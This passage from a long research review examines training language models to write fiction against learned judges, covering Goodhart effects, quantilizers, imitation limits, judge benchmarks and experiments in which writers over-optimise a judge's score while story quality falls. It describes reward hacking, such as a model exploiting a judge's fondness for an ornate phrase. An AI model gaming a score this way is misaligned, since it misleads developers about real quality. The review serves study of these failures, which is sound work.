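Here $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible responses, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise the bound. If the gain grows with the square root of $\log M$, then going from 5,000 comparisons to 50,000 raises it by about 13%, which is a small improvement for so much extra work when every comparison needs an expert reader.

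The researchers tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter judge in place of people, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest learned judge, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in peak quality, against 80% for growth with the square root of $M$. Growth with $\log M$ fitted almost as well as the predicted curve. The prompts covered code, mathematics and other topics, so the result provides little direct evidence about fiction. The theory also assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, which is unrealistic for most tasks but less so for taste, where very similar texts can differ greatly in quality.

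### Errors that wipe out the gain

The best-of-16 calculation assumed normally distributed errors, which are rarely extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows.

Suppose the chance that a judge overrates a story by more than $t$ points is $1/t^3$. The judge then overrates one story in a billion by more than 1,000 points. A model that wrote such stories 1% of the time, and otherwise wrote as before, would raise its average score by at least 10 points. Its KL divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.15, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. The drift penalty would therefore be small, even though 99% of the stories would be no better and the rest could be nonsense. If the judge's errors were normal with standard deviation 1, the same change would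 require a divergence of about 5,000.

Selection fails for the same reason. If quality is normally distributed, the chance that a story is 10 standard deviations better than average is less than one in $10^{23}$, while the chance that this judge overrates it by 10 points is one in 1,000. Nearly every story that scores above 10 is therefore an ordinary story that the judge overrated. Kwa and colleagues prove that as the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected texts approaches that of unselected texts.

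The authors note that a bounded score, such as a mark from 1 to 10, prevents this kind of failure because it limits the size of the judge's errors. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random and model-written texts and searching for sequences with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, so they concluded that heavy tails probably do not explain the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. They suspect instead that the judges' errors depend on the quality of the text.

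When a judge's errors depend on a story's quality, they can do harm even if they are modest. In an example adapted from theirs, a judge scores very good and very bad stories exactly, but its scores for stories within one standard deviation of average quality have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling stories that the judge overrated, and even the strictest selection by score cannot raise average quality above the top of the middling range. A judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this weakness, so a developer also needs to know how accurate the judge is at each level of quality.

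### Is judging simpler than making?

The main argument for optimising a score is that judging is easier than making. Many people who could not write a good novel can recognise one. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* quotes an extreme version of this argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said that a fast enough search method would reduce writing plays as good as Shakespeare's to the seemingly easier problem of programming a computer to recognise great art. He added that it was an empirical question how well a network could learn to do this from experts' preferences.

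Swamy and colleagues studied a testable version of the argument. A reward model learns from people's choices, so it cannot contain more information about their preferences than the choices themselves. Training the language model directly on the choices, as DPO does, should therefore work at least as well as using a reward model. They prove that both methods produce the same language model under idealised conditions. One condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of scoring functions.

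In Swamy and colleagues' experiments on summarising posts, the route through a reward model still did better. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, although both routes used the same data, starting model and optimiser. The researchers propose that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, and that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the rule for writing one. Training can then learn the judging rule from limited data and use computation to find writing that satisfies it.

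This explanation predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as complex as making, and two experiments tested this. The first used two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. The second scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. A judge must know the reference summary to apply that rule, and a model that knows it can write it out. In this test the advantage disappeared. Reward models much smaller than the language model also picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones, which fits this explanation.

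Both methods in these experiments learned from preferences rather than expert examples. The paper argues that similar reasoning applies to imitation, because a developer could infer the experts' aims from their examples and then optimise for those aims. It cites supporting results from other work, but its own experiments do not show that learning from a judge works better than learning from good examples.

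Whether the gap exists for taste depends on how complicated a good judge of stories has to be. Some faults are easy to detect, such as a slip in point of view, a stock phrase or a character who changes name. Learning to spot them is probably far easier than learning to write, so optimising a judge's score should be a good way to remove them. Judging whether an ending suits its story is harder. A reader may have to see what the earlier events set up and imagine what else could have happened, which is much of what the writer had to do. If Sibley was right that no list of checkable features settles such questions, there is no short rule for the judge to learn.

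The fact that people find judging easier than writing also doesn't show that judging is simpler for a network to learn. An ordinary reader brings years of language and experience to a novel, and a network has to acquire some equivalent. Pretraining supplies part of it to both the judge and the writer. Repeating Swamy and colleagues' comparison of small and large judges on fiction would be a useful test. If a small judge ranked good stories as reliably as a large one, that would suggest that judging them is comparatively simple. Swamy and colleagues also note that a varied group's choices can be circular, with story A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, and no single score can represent such choices.

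### What holds imitation back

A model trained only on finished books never encounters its own mistakes during training, so if it contradicts an earlier fact in chapter two, it has no example of how to continue. If each sentence has a 1% chance of going wrong and the model never recovers, a 30-sentence story stays sound 74% of the time and a 300-sentence story 5% of the time. The account of GPT-2 and music cites this weakness as the cause of texts that started well and ended in endless repetition.

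That account dates from 2019 and 2020, and the assumption that a model never recovers from a mistake is too pessimistic for later models, which can often recover as they continue writing. Swamy and colleagues doubt that the standard argument applies to language models, because a model that cannot go back and delete a word may gain little from detecting that the word was wrong. Still, the calculation is a reason to expect imitation to do better on a single page than on a novel.

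Imitation may also teach a model an author's surface habits more readily than her structural choices. A 450-word story offers hundreds of tokens from which to learn her sentence length and vocabulary, but her decision to hide a death until the last paragraph may show clearly in only a dozen. The likelihood loss counts every token equally, so most of the early improvement comes from learning habits that appear throughout the text. Learning the structural choices also lowers the loss, because it helps the model predict those dozen tokens, but a small set of books may not contain enough examples to learn from.

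Imitation is also limited by the level of the experts. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a simple version of this limit. If a model perfectly imitates a group of experts who each supply an equal share of the answers to the same questions, it earns the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's reward.

A language model can get past this limit if its temperature setting is lowered, which makes it choose its most probable continuations more often. If a group of chess players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise spread their choices evenly over six worse moves, a model that imitates them also finds the best move 40% of the time. At the lowest temperature it always plays their most common choice, which is the best move, because individual mistakes cancel out as they would in a vote.

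Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with real games from the website Lichess. Models trained only on players rated up to 1,000, or up to 1,300, played at about 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data, since a vote only helps if the players make different mistakes.

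Unlike a chess position, which usually has a best move, a story rarely has a best next sentence. Good writers differ partly because they make different mistakes, but mostly because they are attempting different things. A vote among them on each word would remove slips of grammar and continuity, but it would also finish "The kettle had gone" with "cold" every time, making the story predictable throughout. Sampling at low temperature has a similar effect, so it gives up the variety that training with forward KL preserved.

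Other ways of surpassing the experts look more promising for fiction. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat every expert when each is good at a different part of the task, as when one novelist excels at dialogue and another at landscape. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three routes: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They studied these with simulated experts and a graph of facts, so the results may not carry over to prose.

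The ceiling on imitation may be higher than it sounds. Authors and editors choose what to keep in a published novel over many drafts, so a model trained on it imitates writing better than the author could produce in a single attempt. The ceiling also makes no practical difference until a model writes nearly as well as the examples it imitates.

### Between mimicry and maximisation

In blog posts from 2015, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a choice between mimicry and maximisation. Copying a person can be harder than doing equally good work in another way, and a poor copy may be worse than a modest original. A model that copies a novelist's habit of opening five subplots, but cannot keep track of them, would write a better novel with one. Maximising a person's evaluation avoids this problem, but works only as long as outputs can't score well by exploiting errors in the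 evaluation.

Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise with a guarantee in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer begins with a trusted source of outputs, such as a model fine-tuned on exemplars. It ranks that source's possible outputs by score and then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of taking the very best. No output can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. For any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to measure, it follows that

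$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{cost}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\text{cost}]$$

If the source copies a published paragraph once in 10,000 stories, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% does so at most once in 1,000, even if the judge scores the copied paragraph highly. In the earlier example with normal errors, picking from the top 10% raises the judge's score by about 2.5 and quality by about 1.24, almost exactly as much as best-of-16 does. The quantilizer can make an output at most 10 times as likely, compared with 16 times for best-of-16. Multiplying probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ has no such limit unless the score is bounded.

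The guarantee is more useful against rare disasters than against bad taste. If half of the source's stories contain a stock phrase that raises the judge's score, the bound for $q = 0.1$ allows the phrase to appear in every story. A quantilizer is also limited to what its source can write, so the top tenth of a dull model's stories may still be dull.

A third position is that writers develop taste through practice. Every choice between two sentences relies on an internal judgement of which is better, and that judgement improves as the writer sees how the choices turn out. An outside judge can therefore be wrong about some stories, as long as it keeps the writer's internal judgement roughly accurate, much as a young novelist can learn from a few partial and contradictory reviews. On this view, training on finished books teaches a model less than it might because the model makes none of the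 choices, whereas in reinforcement learning the judge scores text that the model's own choices produced.

The support for this position comes largely from analogy. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs, with one walking about while the other rode in a basket and saw the same surroundings. Only the walking kitten learned to guide its movements by sight, but this is poor evidence about writing prose. The argument is most convincing where the outside judge's errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel over many stories. If the judge always favours neat endings, the model's internal judgement will acquire the same bias, and more practice will strengthen it.

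## How well judges agree with readers on finished texts

Researchers can check whether a judge's errors are random or one-sided by comparing its choices with people's. They show the judge pairs of texts for which they already know people's preference and count how often it picks the same text, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

A judge's highest possible score depends on whether the test compares its picks with the majority verdict or with individual readers' choices. Suppose readers split 70% to 30% on every pair of stories. A judge that always picks the more popular story matches every majority verdict but only 70% of individual choices. Some tests use the first method and others the second, so the same percentage can mean different things.

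### Predicting Reddit votes

Fein and colleagues tried to make the Reddit votes in LitBench a fair measure of what readers preferred. They left out stories with fewer than ten votes and required the winner of each pair to be the later post, so that extra time online couldn't explain its lead. Longer stories still won 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. That left the 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 for testing.

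Selecting the pairs this way helped more than using a larger dataset. A small reward model trained on 1.03 million pairs, without the correction for length, levelled off at 70% and usually picked the longer story. Another, trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to the order of posting, levelled off at 65%.

The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs, and the best reward model agreed on 78%. GPT-4.1 agreed on 70%, and two small open models on 58% and 60%. Trained judges that answer in words did almost as well as the best reward model when they gave only a verdict, but their agreement fell to 72% when they wrote out their reasoning first.

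The trained judge had an advantage because it had learned from tens of thousands of earlier votes on the same forum. Votes there depend partly on when a story is posted and how well known its author is. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found the winners often had a surprising twist or a clever punchline. A judge can therefore score well on LitBench by predicting what this community enjoys, which only partly overlaps with literary quality.

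Agreement was weaker on new stories. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model scored them, and 46 online workers compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. The workers chose the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues report in the paper's 2025 preprint that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance in this test.

Comparing 78% with 56.4% exaggerates the decline, because the first figure uses pooled votes and the second counts individual choices. If 56% of workers had favoured the top story in every pair, the reward model would have agreed with the majority every time. The result is still weak. If the score tracks quality, the best and worst of 64 stories should be far apart, but under the Bradley-Terry formula a 56.4% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.26. With 10 to 13 workers per pair, there were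 only about 460 choices, so sampling error alone could move the figure by four or five points. Two closely related models wrote all the stories, which may have been more alike in quality than those on Reddit, and this could explain the weak result.

### Why judges do worse on texts without obvious errors

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a test, WritingPreferenceBench, to find out whether judges recognise anything beyond correctness. They had 20 language models respond to prompts in eight genres, from poetry and fiction to functional documents such as product manuals. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistency or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then graded the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair of responses only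 if at least two of three annotators agreed which was better, the grades were at least one point apart, and the lengths did not differ greatly. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

On these pairs, four standard reward models averaged 52.7% and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%. Reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, a general test that includes safety violations and factual errors. The researchers conclude that standard training mostly teaches judges to detect errors.

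Some judges did better than these averages. One standard reward model got 62.6% of the English pairs right, far more than chance would explain over 1,200 pairs. The best prompted judge got 68.7%, not much below the best on LitBench. The average for standard reward models is uncertain because two of the four have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, possibly because of a copying error.

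The drop is still real, because it appears in two prompted judges that were tested on both benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% on LitBench and 49.3% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 70.0% to 56.6%.

The filter for errors probably explains only part of this. Fein and colleagues found that bad grammar and incoherence did not generally distinguish the losing texts in the LitBench pairs they read. Length does not explain it either. Both benchmarks control for length, but WritingPreferenceBench does so only loosely. Its preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and its rejected ones 840, which should have helped any judge that favours longer texts.

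Who wrote the texts, and who judged them, may matter more. In LitBench, people wrote the stories and Reddit users voted for the ones they enjoyed. In WritingPreferenceBench, language models wrote all the texts, and annotators followed a rubric that marks down predictable writing. After the filter removed the broken responses, many pairs consisted of a creative text and a competent but predictable one, so a judge that rewards competence has little basis for choosing between them. Some ordinary faults remained, though, because the rubric's grade of 1 covers awkward word choice and rigid templates.

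Three reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring a text did better on average, and Ying and colleagues suggest that judging taste may require such reasoning. The best of the three reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. One of these two is the same size as the best model and from the same family, but it started from a different language model and scored 25 points lower in English. Reasoning also lowered accuracy on LitBench and gave prompted judges no consistent advantage. The starting model may therefore matter more than the reasoning.

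The researchers also emphasise how much accuracy varied by genre. One reward model scored 81.8% on Chinese poetry and 21.7% on English scripts. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were 11 pairs. Someone tossing a coin would get two or fewer of 11 right about 3% of the time, so we should expect a few extreme scores across 21 judges and 16 combinations of genre and language. The results for English scripts are harder to attribute to chance. Of the 14 prompted judges, 13 scored below 50%, which suggests they shared a preference that the annotators did not have. But the scores imply that there were only 23 pairs, and all the judges saw the same ones.

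Prompted judges compare texts much more reliably when the standard is explicit, such as how many of the stated requirements each text meets. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model respond to writing instructions with five requirements, and then to versions with one, two, three and four requirements removed. The judge had to rank the five responses by how fully they met the original instruction. A prompted Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters reached a rank correlation of 93.6 out of 100 with the correct order, and people reached 95.7.

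### Learning from experts' edits

Developers can use experts' edits to capture their taste, instead of collecting rankings of whole stories. In the LAMP dataset, professional writers edited 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, making about eight changes to each. It also includes quality scores from 1 to 10 for the paragraphs before and after editing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) treated every edited version as preferred to its original and used 1,000 of the pairs to train the Writing Quality Reward Model.

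Two separate stories differ in plot, characters and style, so a preference between them doesn't show which difference mattered. The two versions of an edited paragraph share most of their content, so a preference between them concerns the prose. However, a judge trained on these edits learns little about plot or structure, and the worse text in each training pair came from a language model.

The researchers tested the judge on five datasets, four with verdicts from experts and one with verdicts from general users. Its agreement with those verdicts averaged 74.3%. Fein and colleagues ran their LitBench reward model on the same five datasets.

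| Dataset | What each pair compares | Writing Quality Reward Model | LitBench reward model | Prompted GPT-4o | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | A person's text and a model's | 99.8% | 50.2% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Art or Artifice | Long texts by people and models | 80.6% | 47.2% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
| LAMP (test pairs) | Drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 47.8% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
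| Style Mimic | Texts by two people | 67.3% | 66.8% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | Two models' texts, rated by general users | 51.0% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 48.4% |

The first dataset inflates the average. Experts preferred the human text there so consistently that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text with no training in literary quality, got every pair right. Over the other four datasets, the Writing Quality Reward Model averages 68% and Pangram 56%. The reward model therefore does more than recognise AI-written text, but some of its 74.3% average comes from that ability.

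Independent evidence also suggests that the judge tracks quality. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to read short passages by people and language models and rate individual phrases. The writers were more likely to find a phrase creative if it came from a passage that the Writing Quality Reward Model scored highly. Pangram's scores showed no such relationship.

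The LitBench reward model, which was trained only on stories by people, was close to chance on four of the five datasets. It did well on the one that compares two human writers, where it matched the Writing Quality Reward Model, which was trained on edits to model-written paragraphs. Neither model predicted the verdicts of general users on LM Arena. A judge's accuracy on its own benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on other kinds of text or with other groups of readers.

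Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether their judge could pick out better writing among new texts. They fine-tuned models on the experts' edits and used them to write 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts by language models. For each draft, they discarded the revisions that the judge scored below it, then took the top-scoring revision and another at random. Nine writers, recruited through leading American graduate writing programmes, ranked the draft and the two revisions, with three writers for each set. The average rank was 1.58 for the top-scoring revision, 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft, where 1 is best. The difference between the revisions is the best evidence for the judge, because the same editing model wrote both.

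Across these comparisons, the writers agreed with the judge 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. A developer could therefore ignore small differences in score, which predict a writer's preference little better than a coin toss.

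### Picking the best of four stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 1,133 sets of four stories. The judge has to pick the best story in each set, so chance is 25%. GPT-4o, used as a prompted judge, did best among existing systems with 66.3%, which the researchers consider far too low for practical use. Their own trained judge, StoryReward, reached 75.0%.

These figures are higher than they look next to scores on pairs. If the three rejected stories in each set are equally good, and the winner's reward is higher by $g$, the Bradley-Terry formula extends to four options as

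$$P(\text{winner chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+3e^{-g}}$$

A score of 66.3% then makes $e^{-g}$ about 0.17, which corresponds to 86% on pairs. StoryReward's 75.0% corresponds to 90%.

Language models helped produce the labels, however, so a prompted judge's high score may partly reflect tastes that language models share. Four language models first graded the model-written stories. Where their rankings agreed well enough, a majority vote decided the order and people only checked it. People ranked the stories themselves only where the models disagreed strongly. The same concern applies to StoryReward, because a language model chose the winner in more than half of its roughly 100,000 training pairs. The rest include pairs based on readership figures and pairs in which a language model had deliberately damaged a story, for example by spoiling its ending.

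Xia and colleagues ran a second test that avoids this problem. A language model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and human annotators ranked them. StoryReward's top choice was worse than a rival reward model's in fewer than 30% of cases. This is better evidence that StoryReward is useful, at least for choosing among one model's stories.

The Writing Quality Reward Model scored 24.0% on the benchmark, about the same as guessing. It was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, so it may have been unable to recognise a better plot or a more convincing character.

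### What judges wrongly reward

GPT-4o's 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror shows a consistent bias, since random errors would have left it near 50%. In more than nine pairs out of ten, it chose the language model's text over the one experts preferred. In one of Chakrabarty and colleagues' examples, a language model praised the emotional depth of its own paragraph and preferred it to one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. Later judges may have less of this bias, since OpenAI's o3 got 67.7% of the Synthetic Mirror pairs right. But Xia and colleagues found that existing judges did much worse when the best story was by a person.

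Part of the reason may be that judges favour smooth prose. Xia and colleagues grouped their sets of stories by the quality that most separated the best story from the rest. GPT-4o picked the best story 73.3% of the time when that quality was fluency, and 63.7% when it was creativity. Several reward models showed a similar gap. A model trained against such a judge could raise its score by writing more polished prose without becoming more original.

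Rewarding unusual wording instead leads to a different error. A program can measure how rare a phrase is by searching for it in trillions of words, and some researchers have used this as a measure of creativity. The 26 writers in Saakyan and colleagues' study counted a phrase as creative only if it was novel, made sense by itself, and suited its context. The rarest quarter of phrases failed this test in about 91% of ratings. One such phrase, from a passage by GPT-5, described a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs". A quarter of the phrases that writers found creative were more common than average. "Knowing that he wouldn't" is made of ordinary words, but a writer admired its blunt honesty about a character at that point in the story. Sibley would have expected this, because the effect of a phrase depends on what surrounds it.

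Saakyan and colleagues then asked five leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5, Claude 4.1 and 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) to find the phrases that the writers had marked. They scored each model from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of marked phrases it found. On novel phrases, GPT-5 scored 41.3 after seeing some examples, compared with 9.6 for random picks. On phrases that did not suit their context, it scored 13.5, compared with 2.3. The other leading models did about as well, while fine-tuned models, most of them smaller, did worse. A judge with these abilities would often reward a striking image without noticing that it made no sense in context.

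However, the writers themselves did not agree much on which phrases to mark. They called a phrase novel in about 7% of 8,618 ratings, or roughly 600 times, and these marks seem to be spread over 589 different phrases, so two writers can rarely have picked the same one. The same is true of phrases that did not suit their context. Saakyan and colleagues report high agreement, but their measure also counts the many cases where writers agreed that a phrase was ordinary. Low F1 scores may therefore reflect differences between the writers as well as the models' poor judgement.

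Experts and general users also seem to respond to different things. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 count the novel phrases and the badly fitting ones in pairs of passages with known preferences. Experts tended to prefer the passage with more novel phrases, but the number of badly fitting phrases did not predict their choices. General users clearly tended to prefer the passage with fewer badly fitting phrases, while their preference for novelty was weaker and just short of statistically significant. The difference over badly fitting phrases may arise because GPT-5's judgement of fit is closer to that of general users, or because experts tolerate an odd phrase when they like the passage as a whole.

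### What accuracy on fixed texts leaves out

Suppose a judge gives three extra points to any story containing a certain ornate phrase, which appears in one test story in 1,000. About 0.2% of the pairs of stories would include the phrase, so even if the judge got every one of them wrong, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice the flaw from the overall score.

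Training against this judge would expose the error. If the starting model also uses the phrase in one story in 1,000, and its other stories all score the same, training to the optimum raises the share of stories containing the phrase to 2% when the drift penalty $\beta$ is 1, and to 96% when $\beta$ is 0.3. A second judge that made more errors, but at random, would score worse on the benchmark but do less damage in training.

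Tests in which a judge selects among new stories come closer to training, because they use texts that the judge scored highly. But the writing model stays the same, and the selection is mild. Picking the best of 64 stories corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the starting model, and training can go much further. To learn how a judge affects a writing model, researchers have to train the model against that judge and have readers compare the results. In one such experiment with stories, the model trained against the more accurate judge wrote worse stories.

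## Experiments that optimise a judge's score for stories

Raychev and colleagues ran that experiment. Their reader, which rated the stories worse, was another language model. Researchers often have a model evaluate the results because training can produce many thousands of stories at dozens of stages, more than people can read.

### A more accurate judge, but worse writers

Raychev and colleagues built all their models from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter (32B) version as a reference judge, using 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench. It picked the story with more votes in 79% of 1,000 other pairs. They then had it label about 21,800 further pairs and trained smaller judges, from 0.6B to 14B, to reproduce its verdicts.

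Each size of judge had an answer-only version and a reasoning version. The answer-only judges were fine-tuned on the correct verdicts. The reasoning judges, which write an analysis before giving a verdict, were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge more often than the answer-only judge did. At 4B, reinforcement learning raised a reasoning judge's agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%.

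The writers, which ranged from 0.6B to 8B, learned by online DPO, with a small judge comparing each new pair of stories in both orders. Every ten steps the researchers saved a batch of stories, and the reference judge compared batches from different stages and runs. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, in which a lead of $g$ points corresponds to a win rate of

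$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-g/400}}$$

With a lead of 100 points, a writer's stories would win 64% of comparisons.

The researchers compared the two forms of judge in eight settings, each with one size of writer and one size of judge. The writer trained by the answer-only judge reached the higher peak in seven of them, all except the one with the smallest writer. Its lead averaged 126 points over all eight, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. In five settings the lead was too large for sampling error in the comparisons to explain, but the researchers report only one training run for each combination, and a second run might have come out differently.

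A separate set of runs, in which every writer and judge had 4B parameters, shows the decline in detail. The reference judge rated the writer trained by the reasoning judge at 803 at step 320 and 501 at step 460. By those ratings, stories from step 320 would beat stories from step 460 about 85% of the time. Over the same 140 steps, the writer's rating from the judge that was training it rose from 1,808 to 1,971. The two judges' ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions are comparable, but a rising rating from the training judge and a falling one from the reference judge is the pattern of over-optimisation. The writer trained by the answer-only judge peaked at 961 on the reference judge's scale.

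The researchers also used the same 4B model as a judge without training it to judge. Writers trained with this judge peaked at 542 when it reasoned first and at 476 when it did not, so training the judge helped in both forms. At step 460, the untrained reasoning judge's writer was ahead of the trained one's by 542 to 501, but ten steps earlier it had been behind by 414 to 577. The ratings fluctuate too much for the lead at step 460 to mean much.

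More training could also make a judge less useful. A reasoning judge from step 250 of its training, with 79.2% agreement, produced a better writer than the same judge at step 300, with 82.3% agreement. Raychev and colleagues hypothesise that reinforcement rewarded any reasoning that ended in the right verdict, and that some of this reasoning worked on Reddit stories but not on the writer's later ones. The two forms of judge also learned by different methods, so the experiment can't establish that reasoning caused the problem.

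Larger judges trained better writers. Replacing the 4B answer-only judge with a 14B one raised a 4B writer's score by about 160 points on the scale used for all the runs. Swamy and colleagues had found little benefit from using larger judges for summaries. The result for stories differs, but Raychev and colleagues warn that parameter counts alone don't show whether judging is harder than writing.

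A weaker drift penalty also helped. The researchers tried five values of the penalty's weight, $\beta$, between 0.1 and 0.002 with an answer-only judge, and the smallest gave the highest rating. These runs ended at step 260, so they don't show whether a weak penalty does harm later in training.

All these ratings depend on the reference judge, which learned its standard of quality only from Reddit votes. It is also an answer-only model from the same family as the judges it rates. Raychev and colleagues suggest that judges may revert to their original models' preferences when they read unfamiliar stories, in which case the reference judge might favour writers trained by judges like itself. To test this, they had a different Qwen3 model, with 235B parameters, compare the best stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the answer-only writer's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (17 of 40 for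 the 4B judges and 25 of 40 for the 14B judges). They consider this result inconclusive, so it remains uncertain whether the reasoning judges' writers were really worse. There is stronger evidence that one judge's score can rise while another's falls.

### Retraining the judge on written critiques

The small judges in that experiment stayed the same while the writers changed. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested what happens when an expert keeps correcting the judge. Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories on suggested topics, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. Opus wrote a critique of each story, then gave the story a score out of 100. Its instructions were to favour coherence and sound technique and to disfavour clichés, explicit philosophical musings and overwrought prose.

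Ye and Benton first measured the best and worst cases. In the best case, the writer trained directly on the expert's scores, and its average score rose by 39 points. This took roughly 150,000 gradings. Further training led to mode collapse, in which outputs become nearly alike, so the researchers chose a stopping point by hand. In the worst case, the judge was a second copy of Qwen3-8B with the same instructions as the expert. The writer began to over-optimise within a few hundred steps, and training on the weak judge's scores recovered only 8% of the gain, or about three points. Even this figure depends on the expert, because the researchers used its scores to find the best stage of training.

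They then looked for ways to get more of the 39 points without so many gradings. In one version the expert improves the weak judge's instructions:

1. The current writer produces new stories, and the expert writes a critique and a score for each.
2. The expert compares ten of its own gradings with the weak judge's and writes a rubric to bring the two closer. The researchers generate 20 rubrics this way, test each on 800 graded stories, and average the scores that the weak judge gives under the best three.
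3. The writer trains against the weak judge for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades 100 of the latest stories. If its average score has not dropped by more than one standard deviation, the writer trains for another 50 steps. Otherwise the process returns to the first step.

The researchers check this often because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse. Most of the expert's work goes into these checks and into choosing between rubrics, since writing a rubric takes only ten graded stories. The method recovered up to 35% of the gain, nearly all of it before the second round of rubrics. After that, new rubrics did little to correct the weak judge, even though the expert wrote them. Adding a few of the expert's gradings to the judge's prompt generally worked less well, except when the researchers gave it separate examples for each story topic.

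The other version updates the weak judge's parameters instead of its instructions. The judge first learns to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores for 3,000 to 20,000 early stories. After every 500 to 800 steps of the writer's training, the expert grades 1,500 to 10,000 new stories, and the judge trains on those as well.

| How the weak judge learned | Share of the 39-point gain | Expert gradings, compared with direct training |
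|---|---|---|
| Original instructions only | 8% | A few, to choose when to stop |
| Rubrics from the expert | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, smaller batches | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, largest batches | 100% | 3 times fewer |

The critiques were more useful than the scores. A judge that learned only from the critiques did as well as one that had both when the batches were smallest. With the largest batches, a judge that learned only from the scores allowed over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update. The score-only judge also gave its score without writing anything first, so the lack of critiques may not explain all of its weakness.

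Writing out reasons therefore seems to have helped in this experiment and hurt in the previous one. Ye and Benton's judge learned to give the same reasons as the expert, whereas Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges could give any reasons that led to the right verdict. The expert also kept Ye and Benton's judge up to date.

To isolate the effect of updating the judge, Ye and Benton used each round's judge to train a new writer from scratch. The judges agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but after several hundred steps of training, those from later rounds agreed with it better. The judges from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, and the one from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained writer's stories, did not. A judge therefore needs training on examples of what the writer will produce later, which a developer can't collect before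 the writer's training begins.

Ye and Benton repeated the experiment with plans for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on a given proposal, and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. Direct training raised the score by 18 points. This time the weak judge, another copy of Haiku, recovered 39% of that gain without help and about 35% with rubrics. Fine-tuning on critiques recovered all of it with a tenth of the gradings. A more capable judge seems to need less guidance to be useful, although the task had also changed.

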